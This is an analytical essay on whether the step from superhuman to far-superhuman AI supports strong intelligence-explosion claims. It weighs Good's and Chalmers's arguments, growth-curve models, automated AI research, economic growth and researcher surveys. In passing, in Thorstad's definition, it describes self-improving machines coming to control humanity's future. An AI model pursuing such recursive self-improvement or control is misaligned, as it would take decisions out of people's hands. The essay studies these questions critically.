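# Does the step from superhuman to far-superhuman AI support the strongest claims about an intelligence explosion?

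## The argument, the premise and the kinds of growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until machines are far more intelligent than people. Many writers call this process "the singularity", but they also use that word loosely for technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences, and strictly for a moment at which speed and intelligence would become infinite. The argument for an intelligence explosion goes from human-level machines to superhuman ones, and then to machines as far above people as people are above mice. It is less clear than it seems how much the claims about ever-faster growth depend on that last step.

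### Good's argument

The classic statement of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagines an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything again. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, using principles that nobody in 1965 could guess.

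The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in the reasoning that this three-sentence passage leaves out. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and its greater intelligence makes it better at designing machines than they are. Then it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

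The argument does not establish how much each machine improves on the last or how long each one takes to develop. Most of the later disagreement is about these two quantities.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers introduces three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. With these, the argument has three premises:

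1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the expansion premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers calls the third premise the "amplification premise"; it is called the "expansion premise" from here on.

The comparison with a mouse is imprecise. *Introduction*, Uziel Awret's (2012) editorial preface to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, uses ants instead, apparently without intending to change the standard. Chalmers suggests that one could instead set a multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, provided that multiple amounts to superintelligence on the scale used. Other advocates of the singularity have asked for a multiple of 100 to 1,000. All of these definitions assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale, which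 Chalmers grants for the sake of argument and then tries to do without. Chalmers also treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts ten times faster is no more intelligent on these definitions, even if it is more useful.

In the first premise, "before long" means within centuries, and in the other two, "soon" means within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" was also reasonable for the later steps but chose decades to be conservative. Some earlier forecasters were much bolder. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, in a 1996 essay he later marked obsolete. The expansion premise is conditional, and its decades begin only when AI+ exists, so these missed forecasts do not count against it.

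The other qualification is the phrase "absent defeaters", which Chalmers adds to every premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, a general loss of interest, or a superhuman AI that sees no advantage in building its own replacement. Chalmers thinks motives of this last kind are the most likely thing to stop an explosion. The expansion premise is therefore a claim about what AI+ could bring about if nothing interfered, and someone could accept it and still expect that people will choose to prevent AI++ from ever existing.

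The definition of a defeater is deliberately narrow, because if it covered anything that might prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. If an AI+ tries to build a better successor and finds that it can't, the premise is false, and the failure doesn't count as a defeater. Resource shortages are harder to classify, as Chalmers admits, because a system without enough energy or money might have an ability it can't use or might lack the ability.

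### One improvement or a long run of them

Chalmers supports the extension premise with an argument about methods of making AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He claims that AI, if it comes, will come from an extendible method. Its makers will then soon be able to extend the method, and extending it will give them AI+. The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first.

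Not every method of producing human-level intelligence can be extended to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody has found that doing it better produces geniuses. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since programmers can nearly always improve a program or learning algorithm once a first version works. Chalmers thinks that if emulation came first, emulated brains running on fast hardware or in large clusters would help researchers find a method that can be extended.

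An opponent can still hold that humans are at a limit of possible intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path upward, or that humans can create intelligence only up to exactly their own level. Chalmers sees little reason to accept any of these, and that seems right, because each would be a remarkable coincidence.

Strictly, the extension premise covers a little more than one step, since AI begins at the level of an average person and AI+ is beyond the level of the cleverest person. But the distance is short, and one method, improved once or a few times, might be enough to get from AI to AI+.

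The expansion premise instead requires a chain of improvements. The first AI+ has to build a significantly more intelligent successor, that successor has to do the same, and so on until the total gain is as large as the gap between a mouse and a human. The number of rounds depends on the gain per round. Suppose AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence. That takes seven rounds if each system is twice as intelligent as its maker, and 49 if each is 10 per cent more intelligent. A thousandfold increase takes 10 and 73 rounds respectively.

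An exchange between Chalmers and the AI researcher Drew McDermott shows how little the support for one premise helps the other. McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In a 2012 reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that "small finite extendibility is enough" for the extension premise and that extendibility plays no role in the case for the expansion premise. He agreed that a single method was unlikely to lead all the way from AI to AI++, and said that more intelligent systems would have to keep coming up with new methods.

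This answers McDermott. It also means that the long record of engineers improving their first working versions, which is decent evidence that AI+ would follow AI, provides very little evidence on whether a machine 48 generations later could still improve on itself by another 10 per cent. To argue that it could, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers wrote in the reply that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on this thesis.

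Chalmers's argument for the run of improvements contains no dates, so alone it would establish only that AI++ arrives eventually. The claim that it arrives soon depends on an extra assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so that later rounds take much less time than the first. For 49 rounds to fit into thirty years, they can average at most a little over seven months each.

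The expansion premise is by far the most ambitious of the steps beyond human level, but it requires less than it may seem to. People must be able to build at least one type of AI system that can build better systems of its own type, and this must be able to continue for a limited number of rounds. Chalmers uses 100 as an example.

### Kinds of growth

The expansion premise specifies how much AI will improve and by when, but not how growth will proceed in between. If a thousandfold increase counts as AI++, constant growth of 26 per cent a year for thirty years would satisfy the premise. Stronger claims about an intelligence explosion also specify the shape of the growth curve, and the names for these curves are easy to confuse.

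Growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 gains one unit each time, so its absolute growth is steady while its relative growth falls from 100 per cent to 50. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 doubles each time, so its relative growth is steady while its absolute growth rises. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that this makes "accelerating" ambiguous. Steady doubling accelerates only in absolute terms. Evidence that AI gained more this year than last year, on whatever scale, is therefore not enough to show that its relative growth rate went up.

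Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its relative growth rate and doubling time are constant. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faster growth that many models conflate. In super-exponential growth, the relative rate rises without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held throughout. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known example of singular growth. Logistic growth starts out much like exponential growth, then slows and levels off beneath a ceiling.

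The table gives an invented example of each. Every row starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Year 1 | Year 1.75 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 a year | 2 | 2.75 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Exponential | doubles every year | 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | yearly multiple is 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 2 | 5.3 | 8 | 1,024 | 69 billion |
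| Singular | each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 | 8 | no finite value | none | none |
| Logistic | flattens out below a ceiling of 20 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 19.1 |

In both the exponential and singular rows, the quantity doubles in the first year. In the singular row, the second doubling takes six months, the third three months, and the fourth about six weeks. The quantity therefore reaches 16 in less than two years, by which time steady doubling has brought the exponential row to about 3.7. After ten rounds, about 17 hours before the end of the second year, the singular row has passed a thousand. Steady doubling takes ten years to get there. Each round doubles the quantity in both rows, so the whole difference comes from the rounds getting shorter. Whether real rounds of AI improvement could keep getting shorter like that is a question about the growth curve.

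Growth can be super-exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, as singular growth does. Ord gives the case of a capability measure that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but the measure would still be finite at every date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects any real quantity to become infinite, and Chalmers expects the laws of physics to prevent it. A curve that reaches infinity in finite time can still be the best available description of growth over some period. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18. The model's interesting claim is about the growth before month 18.

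Even plain exponential growth can be very slow or very fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. The first rate misses the deadline in the expansion premise by centuries, while the second meets it.

Self-improvement alone does not determine which of these curves growth follows. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a counterexample to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, more intelligence always means faster improvement, but growth is barely faster than linear. A feedback loop therefore does not guarantee an explosion. Whether machine design behaves this way is an open question. The post's author thought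 it plausible by analogy with chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains.

A quantity can also change from one kind of growth to another. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, calculated that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The exact date was mostly a joke, but the fit was serious. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, examined data from 10,000 BCE onwards and found that population growth was exponential at first, gradually became super-exponential, and became hyperbolic around 1700. Extrapolating that hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. More than two centuries of hyperbolic growth turned out to be a poor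 basis for predicting later growth.

Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity must show that fast growth will last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, not just that growth is fast now. That is a fair demand on the expansion premise, which covers an increase of that size. It is less clearly fair to someone who claims only that AI progress will speed up for a few years.

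### The order of the tests

So the first test is to sort the growth claims by whether they depend on the expansion premise.

The next test is whether each system's gain over its predecessor is as large as the one before. Shrinking gains would undercut Chalmers's main argument for the premise, but even gains that hold steady or grow would leave the timing open. Either result depends on how intelligence is measured, since the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, so the choice of measure comes third. With a measure chosen, one can derive a growth curve and work out what the rounds of improvement would have to be like for growth to be exponential, super-exponential or singular.

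The remaining tests use evidence. Estimates of the returns to AI research bear on whether fully automated research would speed up, at least at first. A search for bottlenecks can show how much a slow task or scarce input would hold back the rest. Estimates of the limits come last because they bear most directly on the mouse-sized gap. A process can accelerate and still reach its limit long before AI++.

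## Which growth claims need the premise

Writers on the intelligence explosion make at least six different claims about growth and often support one with an argument for another.

- **Superhuman AI:** AI passes the best humans.
- **Compressed progress:** for a while, AI advances that would have taken years take months.
- **Explosive economic growth:** world output grows about ten times as fast as it does now, so roughly 30 per cent a year instead of 3.
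- **Far-superhuman AI:** AI++ arrives.
- **Rising growth rate:** the relative growth rate of AI's intelligence keeps going up while that intelligence multiplies hundreds or thousands of times.
- **Singular growth:** AI's intelligence follows a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date.

We can sort the growth claims by asking which could still be true if the expansion premise is false, and which follow if it is true.

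### If the premise is false

The premise could be false because AI++ never comes, or because it comes centuries after AI+ instead of decades. The first case is the harder test, so this section assumes that machines become slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human and can never go further.

The claim of superhuman AI is true in that world, since it needs only the extension premise. The claims of far-superhuman AI and a rising growth rate are false, because intelligence has no room to multiply a hundredfold. Both could still be true if AI++ arrived later than the premise says. If the relative growth rate of intelligence rose evenly from 2 to 5 per cent a year over two centuries, intelligence would increase almost a thousandfold, but the premise would still be false because AI++ would arrive well over a hundred years too late.

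The main arguments for compressed progress and explosive economic growth work with machines at about human level, even though both sound like consequences of machines far cleverer than people.

### More researchers, or faster ones

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of advances fit into months or less, which this report calls compressed progress. The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so this usage is likely to spread. The claim is much weaker than Good's or Chalmers's, and readers can't assume that an "intelligence explosion" in a recent paper involves AI++.

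The mechanism is a growing workforce. AI systems take over research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. The AI systems improve the software, and the improved software adds to the workforce again. Chalmers traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI systems to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens per research task, with a time limit of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives the 20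 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert research skills will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

None of this requires the AI researchers to become more intelligent. Chan and colleagues model two extreme cases. In one, every software improvement reduces the computing power needed to run AI at the same level of ability, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. In the other, every improvement makes the systems more capable. Software quality follows the same growth equation in both cases. On central estimates of the returns to research, and with no other obstacle, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

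Compressed progress is therefore possible even if AI intelligence has a ceiling just above human level. AI would become cheaper and more numerous until the efficiency gains ran out. This counts as "AI progress" only if the term covers more than gains in intelligence.

The main objection is that research output does not grow in proportion to the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and have to solve some problems in sequence. Chan and colleagues accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. This objection has less force against a brief speed-up than against a long one, because even if 99 per cent of 20 million copies were redundant, 200,000 would remain. But the copies also need chips for their experiments, and running more copies does not give a company more chips. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this shortage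 as mixed.

An explosion could also come from faster hardware. Suppose human-level AI designs computer chips and doubles their speed every two years of its own working time. If it runs on each new generation of chips, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion. It doesn't require the AI to become more intelligent, so in principle the speed of thought could grow without limit in a finite time even if the expansion premise were false.

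In practice, faster thinking speeds up only chip design. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware also typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Even a short fixed delay would prevent a speed explosion. If the first round takes two years and every round includes six months of manufacturing that faster thinking can't shorten, the rounds take 24 months, then 15, then 10.5, and eventually just over six. Speed then doubles about twice a year, which is four times the original pace but still ordinary exponential growth.

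The inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) does not use the expansion premise, because it starts from technology as a whole rather than from AI. Kurzweil holds that technology advances at an accelerating rate because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and that when one technology approaches its limits, another takes over. Chalmers cites a classification by Yudkowsky that puts this "accelerating change" view in a different school from Good's. If Kurzweil is right, human-level AI is one point on a curve that began long before computers. The curve could continue to AI++, which would make the expansion premise true.

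The weakness of extrapolating from past growth is that growth can flatten out, as it did with world population. Kurzweil replies that a new technology has always appeared when the old one was exhausted. But that past pattern gives no particular reason to expect the next replacement to arrive on time.

### Explosive economic growth from copied workers

Economists have a separate argument for explosive growth that also works with human-level AI. An economy produces output with capital (machines, buildings, computers) and workers. Firms can double their capital by investing, but they can't manufacture people, and population doesn't grow as fast as output, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) examine what happens when machines can also do the workers' tasks. Firms can then build labour too. If they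 double the machines and the AI workers together, output doubles, and part of that output pays for more of both.

An invented example shows how growth can then speed up. Firms reinvest a fifth of output in their stock of machines and AI workers. Each unit of the stock produces half a unit of output a year, and 5 per cent of the stock wears out annually. The stock grows by a fifth of a half, less 5 per cent, which is 5 per cent a year, so growth is only exponential. But if new ideas double what each unit produces, the stock grows by 15 per cent a year, and after another doubling, by 35 per cent. By the end there are far more AI workers and they have better technology, but they are no more intelligent than at the start.

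Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. If technology improves at a steady pace, the growth rate of a fully automated economy rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. If AI also does the research, output can reach infinity at a finite date in some versions of the model. This is Ord's distinction between super-exponential and singular growth, applied to the economy rather than intelligence.

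*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against growth about ten times as fast as today's. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, but that nobody should yet be very confident it will happen.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a related argument about technology. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Once the two are equal, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's pace, which the paper predicts will be enough for a century of technological progress in under a decade. The argument concerns AI that performs better than about 90 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which falls short even of AI+.

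The strongest objection comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones themselves. As automation makes some goods cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still hard to produce, and the slow growth of those things limits overall growth. Suppose every product needs ten equal stages of work, and machines come to do nine of them instantly. If people still do the tenth at their old speed, output can rise at most tenfold. Land, energy and raw materials may have the same effect, since nobody can copy them like software.

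Defenders reply that the set of human tasks may shrink quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The reply therefore shows that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

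AI++ might help here, because a much more intelligent machine could presumably automate more of the remaining tasks. But progress may be limited by something other than intelligence, such as time. Concrete takes time to set, and drug trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse, however clever the designer. The case for explosive growth depends mainly on how wide a range of work AI can do, whereas the expansion premise is about how intelligent AI can become.

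### If the premise is true

If the expansion premise is true, AI+ exists, and nothing interferes, then AI++ arrives within decades, but surprisingly little else follows.

Steady doubling every two years would meet a thirty-year deadline ten years early, at a constant relative growth rate. The deadline could be met even with a falling rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows linearly by 33.3 a year reaches 1,000 after thirty years, while its relative growth rate drops from over 3,000 per cent in the first year to a little over 3 per cent in the last. The premise is compatible with that path, though nobody predicts it.

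Compressed progress doesn't follow either, because AI could reach AI++ by continuing to improve at the same pace. On the economy, Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much if experiments, supply chains and regulation took as long as they do now.

A rising growth rate needs at least three further conditions. First, the gain per unit of time has to keep rising, so rounds of improvement must get shorter or gains must get larger, without a change in one offsetting the change in the other. The proportionality thesis covers the size of the gains but not the length of the rounds. Second, the pattern has to last through every order of magnitude, with no bottleneck or ceiling. Third, intelligence needs a scale on which percentages are meaningful. Celsius is not such a scale, since a day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as a day at 10,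 and test scores may have the same problem.

Singular growth requires even more, because infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. It isn't enough for each round to be shorter than the last. Suppose intelligence doubles in each round, and round n lasts 12/n months, so the rounds last 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on. The growth rate rises without limit, but so does the total time, so growth never becomes singular. A minimum round length, even one day, also rules out singular growth, because only finitely many rounds can fit before any given date.

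If singular growth only describes some stretch of the curve, as Ord and Chalmers treat it, then it also need not lead to AI++. Intelligence could follow a hyperbolic curve for two years and then level off at five times the human level, in which case the expansion premise would be false.

| Claim | Could it be true if the premise is false? | Does it follow if the premise is true and AI+ exists? | What it mainly depends on |
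|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Yes | Already assumed | The extension premise |
| Compressed progress | Yes, with cheaper, faster or more numerous AI researchers | No | Returns to research, and enough chips for experiments |
| Explosive economic growth | Yes, with copied human-level workers | No | AI that can do nearly all kinds of work |
| Far-superhuman AI | Only if it comes late | Yes, within decades if nothing interferes | A long enough run of improvements |
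| Rising growth rate | Only if AI++ comes late | No | Gains per unit of time that keep increasing |
| Singular growth | For a limited stretch, or if AI++ comes late | No | Rounds that shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite |

Far-superhuman AI is the only new claim that follows from the premise. People can expect AI research to speed up dramatically without accepting the premise, and they would need a further argument to predict hyperbolic growth even if they accepted it.

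### Thorstad's hypothesis and the burden of proof

Critics of the singularity usually attack several of these claims at once. Thorstad, following an earlier collection of essays, defines a singularity hypothesis by three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad argues against, the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents grows exponentially or hyperbolically for a long time, and the discontinuity comes when machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's future.

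The singularity hypothesis combines far-superhuman AI with a claim about the shape of growth, and that shape is a little unclear. Thorstad describes the growth as "rapidly accelerating" and treats hyperbolic growth as the most common model, but also counts prolonged exponential growth. A good argument against hyperbolic growth therefore would not rule out the version with steady doubling, which is all the expansion premise needs. Thorstad also separates the hypothesis from "weaker economic claims" about explosive growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration, so it would be a mistake to cite the paper against the economists' models.

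Thorstad's first argument is about the burden of proof. He counts the singularity hypothesis as an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low probability before one looks at the evidence and needs strong evidence to become credible. Its defenders must therefore give "many excellent reasons" for it. It isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Thorstad thinks it right to give the hypothesis low credence until they supply those reasons.

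The rule is hard to fault, but a defender can dispute the low starting probability, because whether a thousandfold increase in twenty years is extraordinary depends on the field. It would be absurd for crop yields, but it is about what Moore's law delivered in computing, where hardware capacity doubled roughly every two years for decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with improvements in training methods, rose between 100,000-fold and a millionfold in the roughly four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The defender can add that in most fields the discoveries do not do research. A new drug doesn't look for further drugs, so the record of drug discovery may be a poor guide to what happens when research produces AI that can do research itself.

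Thorstad reasonably answers the first half of this by saying that computing power is not intelligence. If it were, fifty years of doubling would have made machines about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks for a notion of intelligence that makes a claim that large both true and useful to the argument. The defender's comparison works only if intelligence rises roughly in step with the inputs, and nobody can check that without choosing a measure of intelligence.

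Still, the reply somewhat reduces the burden of supporting the expansion premise, which requires only steady doubling at a rate that computing has sustained before. It helps much less with claims of a rising growth rate or singular growth. The best-known precedent for those is world population, which grew roughly ten- to twentyfold over the two thousand years that von Foerster and his co-authors fitted with their curve, and then departed from it. A rising rate sustained through a thousandfold increase would go far beyond that precedent, so Thorstad's demand still applies almost in full to both claims.

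### What AI researchers thought in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about several of these claims separately (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15 per cent of those they contacted. Just under 300 of them answered each question about an intelligence explosion. Most of these questions concerned the period after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

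In one question, respondents judged the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including in AI itself, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median respondent put the chance that this was "broadly correct" at 41 to 60 per cent. AI++ doesn't appear in the argument, which is easier to accept than a forecast because it is about what the feedback "could" cause.

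Respondents were more doubtful about far-superhuman machines. The median probability they gave to AI being vastly better than humans was 10 per cent for two years after high-level machine intelligence and 60 per cent for thirty years after. The thirty-year figure is closest to the expansion premise, which allows decades, although "vastly better" is vaguer than the gap between a human and a mouse. The typical respondent therefore thought something like the premise slightly more likely than not.

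The survey also asked about explosive technological progress. The median probability was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. In line with this conclusion, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 20 per cent figure as support, though "by no means definitive", for the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth.

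Relying on any of these numbers would be unwise. The same survey produced an even chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047 and an even chance that they would be able to take over all occupations by 2116. These two events are nearly the same, so the wording of a question can apparently move a forecast by almost seventy years. Some of the forecasts also now look too late. Respondents thought it would take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, but Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 an automated system had written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. The workshop's standard is lower than the main conference's, but the result still came much earlier than respondents expected.

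Newer evidence of this kind is thin. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a further round in 2024, with results "coming soon". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading labs. That difference might come from what lab staff see or from the kind of person who joins a lab, and 25 interviews can't separate the two. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.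 A researcher could favour that policy without believing that AI++ will ever arrive.

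## Testing whether each generation gains as much as the last

Chalmers supports the expansion premise with a proof by induction. Induction shows that something holds for every member of a series by showing that it holds for the first member and that, if it holds for any one member, it holds for the next. The logic is valid, so the argument can fail only if one of its premises is false. The doubtful premise is that each generation of AI can improve on itself by as large a percentage as its maker could.

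### The induction line by line

Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI1" and its maker, human or artificial, "AI0". The difference in intelligence between them is δ (the Greek letter delta), and one system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. AI2 is a system that AI1 creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI1, and so on down the series. The argument then has three lines:

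1. If AI+ exists, AI1 exists.
2. If any member of the series exists, the next one will exist too, absent defeaters.
3. If every member of the series exists, there will be AI++.

The first line is true by definition.

An opponent could object to the third that gains of δ might never add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers answers this by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. Treating δ as a fixed amount instead would greatly increase the number of generations needed. Suppose a person scores 1 and AI1 scores 1.1. If every generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as its maker, the series reaches 100 in 49 generations. If every generation adds 0.1, it takes 990 generations, which would have to average about 11 days each for AI++ to arrive within thirty years.

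Each generation could plausibly gain only a fixed amount. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) considers a machine that uses its intelligence to improve itself, while improvement gets harder in proportion to its intelligence. The two effects roughly cancel, so intelligence grows linearly. If the generations are equally long, each beats the last by the same amount, but the percentage gain shrinks. If the first gain is 10%, the next two are 9.1% and 8.3%, and later ones are smaller still.

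That leaves the second line, which follows from three claims. Two are definitions: each machine is more intelligent than the one that created it, and without defeaters, a machine uses whatever ability it has to create intelligent systems. The third is a claim about the world, that if a machine is significantly more intelligent than its maker, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could create. As in Good's argument, it follows that the machine can create something more intelligent than itself.

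The proportionality thesis is the general form of this claim. Suppose people score 100 and the best machine they can design scores 110. The machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than people, so according to the thesis it can design something at least 10 per cent better than their best, which means at least 121. The next machine can reach 133. But if the best machine people could design scored only 90, exact proportionality would give scores of 81 and then 73 for the next two. The induction therefore also needs a first designer that can design something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers calls the lack of such a designer "failure of takeoff" and thinks the arguments for AI and AI+ already make it unlikely.

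A parody shows why Good's argument needs the thesis. Chalmers heard it from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody believes this, although people have been teaching teachers for thousands of years. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, especially once the pupils' brains set the limit. A defender of the intelligence explosion can say that AI design is different, since designers can replace the machine's "brain" as well as train it, but has to argue for that claim.

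### Steady gains and shrinking gains

McDermott called the induction unsound because a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions exclude such a series, since each machine has to be better than its maker by at least δ. This is correct, but the definitions don't guarantee that such machines will exist. If AI1 is 10 per cent better than its maker and can build only a system 5 per cent better than itself, that system doesn't count as AI2, and the second line of the argument is false.

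To illustrate how returns might diminish, Chalmers uses gains that halve with each generation: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. The table compares this pattern with steady gains and with some slower declines. Every row starts with a gain of 10 per cent.

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | First three gains (per cent) | Most that intelligence can ever reach, as a multiple of the start | Generations needed for a hundredfold increase |
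|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10, 10, 10 | No limit | 49 |
| 1 per cent smaller | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | About 17,000 | 65 |
| 2 per cent smaller | 10, 9.8, 9.6 | About 130 | 144 |
| 3 per cent smaller | 10, 9.7, 9.4 | About 26 | Never |
| 10 per cent smaller | 10, 9, 8.1 | About 2.7 | Never |
| Half the size | 10, 5, 2.5 | About 1.21 | Never |

In every row of the table, each machine is more intelligent than the one that built it, however long the sequence runs. Evidence that machines can build better machines therefore fits every row, including the last, where the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), makes the general point that a system might improve itself infinitely often and still change only by a bounded amount.

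The thesis doesn't have to be exactly true for the expansion premise to hold. If each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 65 generations instead of 49, which does little damage to the premise. But the margin is narrow, because if each gain is 3 per cent smaller, intelligence levels off at about a quarter of the required level. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, and the table supports this for declining gains. The decline would also be hard to detect in time. After five generations, intelligence is 1.61 times its starting level if gains are steady and 1.57 times if they shrink by 3 per cent each time. No existing measure of intelligence is precise enough to distinguish these levels reliably.

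Even growth without limit may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. If the first generation gains 10 per cent and later ones gain a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, the total eventually passes any level, but it takes roughly 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundredfold increase.

Increasing speed does not lead to unlimited intelligence if the gains in intelligence shrink fast enough. Chalmers combines the speed explosion with gains in intelligence, so that each machine is twice as fast as its maker and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and intelligence passes every finite level. If the intelligence gain instead halves with each generation, infinitely many generations still fit into four years, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above that of the people who started the process.

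### Where the thesis might fail

Chalmers gives three ways the thesis could be false. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, as in the lower rows of the table. Or intelligence might not correlate closely with design ability, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be a better designer.

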